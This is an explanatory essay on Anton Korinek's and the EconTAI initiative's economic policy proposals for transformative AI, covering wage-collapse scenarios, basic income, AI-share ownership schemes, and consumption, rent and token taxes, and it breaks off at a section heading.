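# Anton Korinek and EconTAI on economic policy for transformative AI

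## Why does Korinek think economic policy must change?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would affect wages, growth and public policy. He grew up in Austria, earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007 and studied financial crises early in his career. He told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine, that he began turning to AI around 2015, when machine learning was speeding up and his first child had just been born.

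In August 2025, Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia, where he works with the economists Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood. In *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People*, the university described it as the first research center devoted to preparing the economy for AI that may match or exceed human intelligence. EconTAI has no institutional policy platform. Korinek and his co-authors publish their proposals in papers under their own names, listing EconTAI at most as an affiliation, as on the slides for Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025).

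Korinek also has ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025 the company named him to its ten-member Economic Advisory Council, where he served without pay to protect his independence (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). He has since gone on leave from the University of Virginia to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*).

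Disclosure varies between publications. An editor's note on Brookings' *Future tax policy*, a short version of the paper with Lockwood, mentions Korinek's unpaid seat and states that Anthropic had no input or right of review. The title note on the longer version names Brookings but not Anthropic. Korinek made his main diagnosis in 2024, before he held either post, so neither can explain it. The 2026 forecasting model is different because Anthropic's own institute published it and some of its inputs are data on the use of Claude.

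### Three ages and three equations

Korinek explained why he thinks economic policy must change in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, which he wrote for a conference of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the International Monetary Fund. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued it as a working paper in September 2024, eleven months before EconTAI began. The paper starts with the growth of computing power, then discusses the economics and ends with a list of policy challenges.

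Korinek's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task at or above human level. He assumes that robots able to do any physical job will follow soon after. Together, AGI and these robots make up what he and Lockwood call transformative AI, meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work.

The argument runs through three production functions. A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs, and Korinek writes one for each age of economic history. For the Malthusian age, before industry, it is

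Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land, L is human labor and F is the rule that combines them. Technology barely moved and land was fixed, but people multiplied. Each extra worker on the same land added less than the one before, and population grew until the last worker produced just enough to live on. Land was the valuable input, and any one worker was dispensable.

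For the industrial age, capital takes the place of land:

Y = A F(K, L)

K stands for capital, meaning machines, buildings and other things that people can make more of. Technology now improved steadily and capital accumulated, while the number of workers grew slowly, so labor became the bottleneck. Output in the advanced countries rose about 20-fold, and wages rose with it.

The age of AGI adds one more letter:

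Y = A F(K, L + M)

M is AI compute and robots, and L is human labor. Because the production function adds L and M together, a unit of machine work and a unit of human work are interchangeable, and no employer will pay more for one than for the other. Factories can produce M without limit, so no fixed input limits output any longer, and human labor loses the scarcity that made its price high.

Output can rise sharply while wages fall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60% of income goes to labor, that machines multiply until they do nine times as much work as people, and that other capital triples. In the textbook (Cobb–Douglas) form of F, with technology unchanged, output rises about sixfold and the wage falls by 38%. The labor share, workers' part of national income, falls from 60% to 6%.

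Wages can also hold steady or rise under this equation. If K had grown tenfold too, the wage in this example would have stayed the same, and a rising A would have raised it. But people's share of output shrinks as M grows, whatever happens to K and A.

Korinek draws his main policy conclusion from that gap. If output rises so much, a government could take what he calls "a small sliver" of it, give it to the workers whose labor has lost value, and leave nobody worse off. In the example, replacing all lost wages would take less than 4% of the new output. He adds that politics may well prevent this. Whether to distribute the money as a universal basic income or through shared ownership of AI companies is a separate question.

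The eight challenges he lists are inequality and income distribution, education and skills, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust and market regulation, intellectual property, environmental effects, and global AI governance. He spends more of the paper describing these problems than proposing solutions, and most of his detailed proposals are in his other papers.

### The scenarios of 2024

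The three equations describe separate ages, but not how an economy would get from the second to the third. Korinek and Suh modeled that transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide all work into very small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, the frontier of automation moves up the ranking exponentially. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

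Early automation therefore tends to raise wages, because machines make the output of automated tasks abundant and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Past a threshold, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some workers move into tasks that machines already do, and the wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead. Investment pushes wages up, since more capital makes human labor relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulated four versions of it.

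In "business as usual", about 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year and some always remain. Output grows at roughly 2% a year, and wages keep pace. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise a little at first and collapse before automation is complete, while growth settles at 18% a year. In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse in about the third year. In the last scenario, a bout of automation, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse too, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

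The 18% growth rate is more a result of the parameters Korinek and Suh chose than a forecast. Near full automation, the model's growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η. They set A, the yearly output of a unit of capital, at 0.5, the discount rate ρ at 0.04, depreciation δ at 0.1, and η, which governs how strongly households prefer smooth consumption, at 2. That gives 0.36/2, or 0.18. A lower guess for A would reduce the figure sharply.

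The wage results also depend on the model's other assumptions. When Korinek and Suh added an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case. When they let AI speed up research, returns to all inputs rose, including wages.

The dates came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who in May 2023 expected AGI in 5 to 20 years. Counting from the paper's publication, that puts full automation in 2029 or 2044. Forecasts from late 2026 cluster at or before 2029, so the scenario that Korinek and Suh labeled aggressive now looks close to the middle of such forecasts. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance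 of a "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

But the forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while in the scenarios, machines are actually doing the work, including physical jobs. Korinek himself wrote in 2024 that fully capable robots would probably take longer than five years.

### The model of 2026

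In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a newer model to simulate the US economy up to 2030. They assumed that AI exposure is limited to cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). These occupations employ 62% of workers.

The user of the model chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms adopt it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new human tasks appear. In the model, displaced workers then search for jobs, mostly outside their old occupations, and some are unemployed while they look.

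Korinek and colleagues worked through three settings, to which they attach no probabilities.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP against the no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
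| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage against the no-AI path | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

Wages do not collapse generally, even in the extreme case. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, but pay in all other occupations is 34% higher because labor there has become scarce relative to everything else. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on leaving out robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The result also depends on how readily the economy can add capital. If the supply of capital is much less elastic, the average wage in the extreme case ends 9% below what it would have been without AI.

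The "small sliver" of 2024 is somewhat harder to defend given these numbers. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers at their old income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off, but Korinek and colleagues note that no transfer on that scale has ever followed a technological change.

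They also describe a much worse case, in which AI is only moderately productive but replaces many workers, and the economy is slow to add capital. Compensation would then take up 84% of the gain in GDP. The claim that compensation is cheap holds only when growth is very large.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match a professional on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it on 40% of the work it could do. The team ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who completed every question. The median outcome was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it. The survey measures what the public expects and is not evidence about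 which path the economy will take.

Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. The three scenarios barely differ before 2028.

### Objections to the premise

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to displace far less work, and more slowly. He estimates that it will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, published by AI Frontiers, contrasts this with Korinek's 18% a year. The two economists use similar task-based models and differ mostly in the inputs. In the modest scenario, AI handles 4% of tasks with a gain of 0.30 (in logarithms) on each. Multiplying these figures by labor's 60% share of income gives about 0.7%.

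Current data cannot settle the matter. The 2026 calibration starts with AI able to do 14% of tasks and actually used for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. Korinek told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that from a macroeconomic perspective "you can't really see AI anywhere yet". Rapid progress in AI capability is evidence against a low ceiling on the tasks machines can do. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly firms will hand those tasks over, so Acemoglu could be right about this decade and wrong about the next.

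Another objection, from trade theory, is that even if machines are better at everything, people will keep a comparative advantage in the tasks where they are least far behind, and both sides will gain by specializing. The economics writer Noah Smith made this case for human jobs in 2024. Korinek accepts the theory but denies that it protects wages. The theory shows that trade is better than no trade at a given moment, but it doesn't show how the terms of trade (here, what an hour of human work will buy) change as machines improve. Horses still had a comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived, but they lost most of their economic value.

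Suppose a machine writes ten reports an hour and a person writes one. If machine time costs $200 an hour, each report costs $20, so the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If machine time falls to $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour, even though their comparative advantage may not have changed.

The dispute therefore depends on whether compute stays expensive. If it remains scarce and its most valuable uses absorb all of it, people could stay well paid for a long time. Korinek thinks the scarcity will pass because more chips can be made. He wrote in 2024 that the computing power of a $60,000 Nvidia chip would cost far less within a few years. His argument is persuasive for the long run, but Smith's still has some force for the transition.

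Korinek expects some human work to last. He thinks slow rollout, unwritten know-how, distrust of machines, and laws that require a human judge or doctor will delay replacement, but that these barriers will wear away. He expects work to last longer if the human is part of the product, as in therapy, childcare, sport, the performing arts and religious office, or if it involves deciding whether AI systems behave as people want. But he expects demand for human workers to shrink even in these jobs as machines improve.

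This is the least secure step in the argument, since it rests on a guess about what people will want. In their own model, Korinek and Suh found that wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible, if society reserves enough work for people. They call such work "nostalgic jobs", and a rich society might spend a large part of its income on it. Korinek and Lockwood grant that large-scale displacement "is not a certainty", and say they study it because that is where existing policy may need the most rethinking. In the interview with Sablik, Korinek advised governments to draw up a plan for the radical scenarios now and activate it if the evidence starts to point toward them.

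## How would people get an income if wages collapsed?

Any plan for the radical scenarios has to replace wages, because most people live on their pay or on a pension from past work. In an interview with Barbara DeLollis, transcribed by the Singju Post, Korinek said that sharing the gains was the main economic challenge of the age of AI and predicted that the present system would stop working.

Korinek had worked on a replacement for wages before ChatGPT appeared, with Megan Juelfs of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), they first defined the point at which wages collapse, then asked who should still work and what everyone should live on.

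### When work no longer pays for a living

Korinek and Juelfs call labor economically redundant once the market wage is below the cost of subsistence. This can happen if machines do every task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. It can also happen while some jobs still need people, if there are too few such jobs to keep the wage above subsistence. Their example is an economy in which somebody has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. That person's work is essential, but a second worker adds almost nothing, and competition for the job pushes the wage down.

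Workers can be redundant in this sense even when there are plenty of jobs, if those jobs don't pay enough to live on. Redundancy also depends on prices, because people could still live on their pay if machines made food and housing cheaper as fast as they pushed wages down. The paper argues that wages would probably fall faster than prices if machines increasingly outperform people at turning energy and raw materials into output.

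The wait could last decades. If the cost of the machines halves every two years, the wait is 2 log₂(cₘ/c₀) years, where cₘ is the initial cost of replacing a worker in the job most expensive to automate and c₀ is the cost of subsistence. If cₘ is $1 billion and c₀ is $1,000, that is about 40 years. It would be about 20 if costs halved every year.

### Who should stop working first

To decide who should work, Korinek and Juelfs imagine a planner who counts everyone's well-being equally and can assign work and income at will. They start with one person, who values consumption above subsistence, u(c − c₀), and free time, v(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the share of her time she spends working. She could earn w by working as much as possible and has other income T from capital or benefits.

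If w and T together are less than c₀, she does not survive. If T alone covers subsistence, she is better off not working whenever w is at or below

w̄(T) = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The top of the fraction is how much she values the leisure she gives up for the first bit of work, and the bottom is how much she values an extra dollar when she lives on T alone.

In an example with invented numbers, u is the logarithm of c − c₀, v′(1) is 0.5, and subsistence costs $10,000 a year. With $30,000 of other income, an extra dollar is worth 1/20,000, so the threshold is 0.5 × 20,000, or $10,000 a year. With $50,000 of other income, the threshold is $20,000. AI can push people below the threshold by cutting what they can earn and by increasing their other income, which raises the threshold.

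The result depends on assuming that even the first hour of work is a burden. Some standard models assume that it isn't, so in those models everyone works at least a little, however low the wage.

When people differ, the planner gives them all the same consumption and assigns work according to how much each can produce. The least productive have a "comparative advantage in enjoying leisure" and stop working first, because they value an hour off as much as anyone else does and society loses less output when they take it. Among equally productive people, those who get the least satisfaction from their jobs stop first, and someone who loves her job enough should keep it even if its market value falls to zero. As the machines' output grows, everyone else eventually stops working.

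Oddly, the least productive people end up best off, with the same consumption as everyone else and more free time. No government could run such a system, since skilled people would gain by hiding their skills. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that their benchmark ignores incentives and missing information. It still supports a narrower policy point, that making people work for their benefits when they can produce very little uses up their time for almost no gain in output.

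### Targeted benefits first, a basic income later

Nobody can buy insurance against AI making their work worthless, and few people have saved enough to do without it. In 2019, the median American family's net worth covered about two years of income, and 47% of families owned no shares, even through funds. Korinek and Juelfs therefore want public transfers, in a form that changes as labor loses its value.

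While wages still matter, they favor benefits targeted at people with low incomes, because the same money then provides more help to those who need it. They calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all of the federal government's revenue. They would still remove work requirements from existing programs. This would spare people nearly useless work. It should also raise wages, because some recipients would work less and employers would have to pay more for the workers who remain. That effect would weaken as machines became better able to replace the workers who left.

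Once most people need support, Korinek and Juelfs prefer a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. Targeting would exclude few people by then, and it would be more difficult because capital income is much harder for governments to measure than wages. A payment to everyone also carries no stigma. If recipients quit their jobs, Korinek and Juelfs do not count that as a loss of efficiency, because those people had been working only out of need. The taxes that pay for a UBI can still damage the economy.

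They recommend setting up a modest UBI now and tying it to the growth of non-labor income, meaning all national income that is not pay for work. A payment that would be $100 a month in 2030 without AI would then be about $103 in the 2026 model's modest scenario and $181 in its extreme one. The payment would adjust to AI's effects without anyone having to forecast them. But a payment that starts at $100 a month reaches $1,000 only after non-labor income has grown tenfold, and displaced workers may need the money long before then.

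Korinek does not appear to have named an amount or a starting date since 2025. The tax model he published with Lockwood in 2026 includes an equal payment to everyone, but its size is whatever the government's revenue allows. He told Sablik only that society should take care of those who lose out. On slides for the Bank of England in June 2026, he called fiscal policy the best instrument for dealing with labor market disruption. His 2022 proposal is still his most specific, but it does not include the amount a displaced worker would receive.

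Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) also compared eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluating their effects on welfare and people's agency, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up across different scenarios. A DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 policies and recommends phasing in a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent system did the evaluation, so the ranking is a structured judgment, not a measurement of the policies' effects.

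A negative income tax tops up low incomes and shrinks as other income rises. Suppose the top-up is $12,000 for someone with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. A person who earns $10,000 gets a $7,000 top-up, and one who earns $24,000 gets nothing. A $12,000 UBI combined with a 50% tax on the same earnings would leave each of them with as much money as the negative income tax does.

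The two camps are therefore closer than their labels suggest. A negative income tax is targeted and doesn't require recipients to work, which is what Korinek and Juelfs want while wages still matter. But the government must know everyone's income to run it, and Korinek and Juelfs expect that to get harder as more income comes from capital.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

How much money these programs would need depends on whether pay falls in absolute terms or only as a share of the economy. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks many people confuse the two. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he points out that workers as a group lose almost nothing in the extreme 2030 scenario, because 45% of the larger economy is worth about as much as 60% of the smaller one (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). When he extended the scenarios to ten years, only the modest one required any net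 transfer to workers as a group.

Korinek and Lockwood agree that total labor earnings could rise or fall. They add that the usual measures of social welfare put a lot of weight on relative inequality, so a government might want to redistribute more even if nobody's pay fell. As labor's share of GDP shrinks, GDP must grow more to keep total pay constant. If the share falls to 6%, GDP must be ten times as large. In the earlier example with that share, output rose only about sixfold, so total pay fell.

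Workers' outcomes also vary widely around the average. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose while all others gain. A nurse's raise doesn't help an accountant, which is the reason for the transfer of about 9% of GDP that Korinek and his co-authors call unprecedented.

Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment can happen without anyone changing careers, as accountants retire and young people go into nursing instead. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption. With labor's share at 45%, workers would keep about 55 cents of each dollar cut from labor taxes after paying the higher consumption taxes, so a shift worth 5% of GDP would give them 2.75% of GDP. Governments have paid large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid its slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP after abolition.

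His point about retirement is good if the change takes ten years rather than three. The tax shift suits the problem less well. It would help the nurse as well as the accountant, and people without a job would only see prices rise, although Tabarrok grants that they would still need payments. Neither historical example comes near 9% of GDP a year. The American benefits were an emergency measure, and Britain paid its settlement only once.

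### Should governments pay people to work?

Korinek and Juelfs would subsidize work in two cases. The first is when work benefits other people, for example by creating social ties or keeping politics stable. The second is when workers underrate what a job does for them, like someone who is idle and lonely but would be happier with a schedule and colleagues. The right subsidy equals the value of these overlooked benefits. When the overlooked effects are harmful, work should be taxed instead, as when commuters clog the roads or someone wrongly believes he needs to work long hours and would be happier with his family.

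Korinek told Sablik that finding meaning in work does not by itself justify a subsidy. He gave an extreme case in which robots do everything for a penny a day. If people valued the meaning of work and knew it, they would still work for a penny, or volunteer, as many retirees do now.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, wants much larger subsidies. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), which comments on a draft of their tax paper, he argued that the biggest task for public finance will be an economy in which working is the exception. He doubts that a large, permanent UBI would help societies stay healthy through this change. He would rather use tax revenue to heavily subsidize earnings, both for tasks that mean a lot to people but pay little today and for new kinds of work, perhaps in space development.

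Weinzierl presents his doubt about UBI as an intuition. The penny-a-day argument counts against part of his proposal, because people who find a task deeply meaningful might do it unpaid if a UBI covered their living costs. His argument that public finance must keep the political and economic system legitimate is stronger. If widespread idleness threatened that legitimacy, work would benefit everyone, and Korinek and Juelfs's rule would call for subsidizing it. So the disagreement is largely about how big such effects are.

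Research that Korinek and Juelfs cite links job loss to worse mental and physical health, family breakdown and poorer school results for workers' children. Retirement, however, makes people happier on average. They conclude that the social setting matters, and that a society could learn to treat the end of work as a well-earned retirement. But retirees have decades of work behind them and usually a pension they feel they earned, so their experience is weak evidence of how a 25-year-old who has never had a job would fare. Korinek and Juelfs accept that this change in attitude may take a generation, and would let governments support jobs during the transition for people who want them.

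### Ownership as insurance

Cash payments don't change who owns capital. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that inequality could rise sharply even if many well-paid jobs survived, because more income would go to capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the US scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for holdings of public stock. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka cite these figures in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of proposals. They expect computing hardware and robots to become the bottleneck of an automated economy, and nearly all its income to go to the owners of this capital. Inequality would then fall permanently only if policy spread the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, more widely.

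Korinek and Lockwood recommend broadening ownership before labor loses its role. A government can set up a sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money in AI companies and uses the returns for everyone's benefit. Universal basic capital gives individuals the shares themselves. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. Korinek and Juelfs earlier pointed to a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that large corporations give shares to a public fund, which would pay every citizen a yearly dividend.

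Korinek and Lockwood call these schemes insurance because the payout depends on how far AI gets. Suppose a fund holds $30,000 of AI shares for each person and pays out 4% a year. If AI stalls and the shares keep their value, everyone gets $1,200 a year and still has their wages. If AI takes over most work and the shares rise tenfold, everyone gets $12,000 a year. Nobody has to predict which outcome will happen. The shares also hedge the government's budget, since they gain value as revenue from taxes on wages disappears.

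The insurance works only if the fund buys AI shares early, and the government must first raise the money to buy them. Their market price already includes the success that investors expect. If universal basic capital lets people sell their shares, the poorest will probably sell first, perhaps before the shares have gained much. Windfall clauses cost the public nothing, but they are voluntary, so the companies decide how much to promise.

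### Redistribution between countries

Most of these schemes would share the gains within one country. People in poor countries are more exposed because their wages are closer to subsistence and their savings are smaller, and many of them will live far from the companies that profit. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether the income from AI goes to foreign owners or to autonomous machines. A sovereign wealth fund can buy foreign shares, but the countries that most need this insurance have the least money to invest.

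Korinek and Juelfs write that a UBI would do the most good for humanity if it went to every person in the world, which they call "extremely difficult". It would require registers and payment systems that do not exist, and ways to reach people under autocratic governments. Even $100 a year for each person would have cost $790 billion in 2022, about as much as the world's ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No institution can raise taxes on that scale across borders. Korinek and Juelfs look instead to philanthropy and development aid from the companies and countries that gain the most, which would be rich enough to share but not obliged to.

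## What should governments tax when labor income shrinks?

A basic income needs funding, but about three quarters of US federal tax revenue now comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). In their longer *Primer*, they work out what could replace that revenue in each of two stages. In Stage 1, labor loses its role in production but people remain the main consumers. In Stage 2, AI systems also absorb a growing share of what the economy makes.

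### The squeeze on labor taxes

Raising the tax on wages brings in more money until people cut back their work so much that revenue falls. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most a government can raise this way. If capital's share of output is α, labor receives 1 − α, and a wage tax at rate τ collects τ(1 − α) of output. The tax also makes output smaller, because people work less. Let ε be the percentage by which they cut their work when the part of their pay they keep falls by 1%. Revenue is then highest at a tax rate of 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where its share of output is

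(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum is 46% of output at a labor share of 60%, roughly today's US level. It falls to 37% at the 45% labor share of the extreme 2030 scenario, and to under 10% at a labor share of 10%.

Taxes at all levels of US government come to about 25% of GDP. Raising all of that from wages would take an average rate of 42% at today's labor share and 56% in the extreme scenario. If labor's share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on wages would raise that much.

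These figures are shares of output, and the dollar amounts can rise even when the shares fall. In the extreme scenario, the maximum that wage taxes could raise would be about 5% higher in dollars than without AI. The falling share matters if public spending has to grow with the economy, as it generally has. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades.

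Dynan and colleagues also estimate how existing US taxes would affect federal debt. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows an extra percentage point a year for 30 years, and all the additional income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Federal debt ends up lower by 49% of GDP. If the same people received the money as a mix of wages and capital income, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. The reduction is smaller for capital income because Dynan's team assumes it is taxed at only 15%, compared with about 26% for the richest fifth's income as a whole.

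### Why tax consumption?

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement for labor taxes in Stage 1 is a consumption tax, such as a value-added tax (VAT). A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages plus a one-time tax of τ/(1 + τ) on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax is therefore like a 20% tax on both. Someone with $100,000 in savings can buy $80,000 worth of goods, whether the government takes $20,000 at once or collects it on purchases over time. As wages shrink, the part of the tax that falls on wealth still raises revenue.

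An open levy on existing wealth would look like expropriation, and investors would fear another. A consumption tax takes the same purchasing power less visibly, including from retirees who paid income tax on their savings years ago.

The alternative is to tax what capital earns each year. Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile given its risk, from anything above it. If the normal return is 5%, $100 of savings grows to $432 over 30 years. A 40% tax on the return cuts it to 3%, and the savings grow to only $243. Such a tax discourages saving and investment because it takes a larger share of savings the longer people wait to spend, whereas a constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever they spend.

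In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can abolish any tax on the normal return, raise the consumption tax, and adjust the wage tax so that work pays as well as before, all without leaving anyone worse off. This result requires that rich and poor respond to interest rates in the same proportion, that people's relative earning power never changes, and that everyone can borrow. AI would break the second condition by devaluing some people's skills and not others'. People with no savings would gain nothing from the end of capital taxes but would still pay the higher consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge these limits in their appendix. Most of the efficiency argument still holds, but the reform can no longer be guaranteed to leave nobody worse off.

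Their result is also for a constant tax, but they advise raising the rate. If households expect it to go from 10% to 37.5%, they have a reason to buy early, because prices including tax will rise by a quarter.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax would raise all current US government revenue. An income tax of about 31% would do the same. The consumption tax is a percentage of the pre-tax price, so it would make up 27% of what a shopper pays. These rates don't cover any new transfers. Adding the 9% of GDP needed to compensate cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would raise the consumption tax to 51%. It would rise further, to 68%, if capital owners reinvested so much that consumption fell from two thirds of GDP to half.

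In theory, the consumption tax rate could go much higher once nobody works. At 900%, with the revenue shared equally, 90% of each person's consumption would be funded by that revenue, and people would still have the right incentive to save. In practice, people would evade the tax or make more things at home. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return as a second-best way to redistribute. They would also set different consumption tax rates for different products, for example taxing easily monitored digital services more than goods that could move to the black market.

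Weinzierl doubts that such refinements would be worth much, because he expects abundance to keep tax rates low. But rates also depend on how much the government redistributes, and the refinements would matter more at high rates because the economic loss from a tax's distortions rises roughly with the square of its rate. He also considers the shift to consumption taxes less radical than it sounds, and he is probably right. Most rich countries have a VAT, and American tax breaks for saving already make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households.

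Poorer people usually spend more of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of it. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this through transfers, or by applying progressive tax rates to each household's income minus its net saving.

### Taxing AI rents

Economic rent is any return on an activity above the minimum needed to make it happen. If a company would build a data center for an 8% return but earns 20%, the extra 12 percentage points are rent. A government could tax away half of that rent and the company would still build. Taxing rents therefore doesn't reduce efficiency, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax them heavily at every stage.

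The classic source of rent is a fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can increase. Korinek and Lockwood name unimproved land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that cannot be replicated. Another source of rent they name is the monopoly profits that a few dominant AI companies might earn.

Taxing natural resources would not raise much at first. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that income from natural resources is less than 5% of total income, a share that has been fairly flat. Monopoly profits could be much larger, but they are harder to identify, because a high profit may be the reward for a risk that paid off.

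Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $1.1 billion. The investors as a group made 10%, which may be the least they would accept for taking the risk, even though the winner on its own looks like a monopolist earning an enormous rent. A 50% tax on the winner's $1 billion profit would leave them with only $600 million of the $1 billion they invested, so they would not invest again.

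A cash-flow tax avoids this in theory. The government refunds half of every investment when the company makes it and later takes half of the proceeds. In the example, it pays $500 million and receives $550 million, and the investors earn 10% on their own half. But the government must also refund half of the investments that fail, which Korinek and Lockwood say is difficult to implement. They suggest using the corporate income tax in practice, with deductions for depreciation and interest that roughly exempt the normal return.

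The supply of some factors that seem fixed can also grow. A tax on rare earth deposits takes pure rent from known deposits but may discourage exploration for new ones. If a government cannot tell rents from normal returns at all, and its consumption tax has reached its limit, the model supports a higher tax on both together than it would without rents.

### Tokens, robots and compute

Korinek and Lockwood sort the popular tax proposals by whether they fall on things people consume or things firms use to produce. They draw this distinction because the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax final goods should not tax inputs, since input taxes push firms into costlier ways of producing.

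| Proposed tax | What it would fall on | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI-generated text, images or video, for final users | Stage 1 |
| Digital services tax | AI services sold to consumers | Stage 1 |
| Robot services tax | Robot cleaning, care or entertainment for consumers | Stage 1 |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly Stage 2 |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware | Mainly Stage 2 |

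Tokens are the small units of text that language models process. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, because otherwise a firm would pass the tax on in its prices and the next firm would pay it again.

The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that this exemption leaves very little of the original idea, just a regular sales tax or VAT on AI services for consumers. He is right, so a country with a good VAT may not need a separate token tax. The exemption also leaves out all the AI that replaces workers inside firms, the use many supporters of such taxes worry about most.

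Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago wants to tax firms' use of AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), he notes that American firms pay social security contributions for every worker but none for AI. He proposes a tax on the tokens firms use to reduce this difference, starting low and rising with experience.

Moving from labor to consumption taxes would address the same bias more directly. Dynan and colleagues calculate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. But they warn that funding Social Security and Medicare from general revenue would weaken the public's sense that workers have earned these benefits. If that concern makes payroll taxes impossible to remove, Rajan's tax is a reasonable fallback.

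### Taxing technology to steer it

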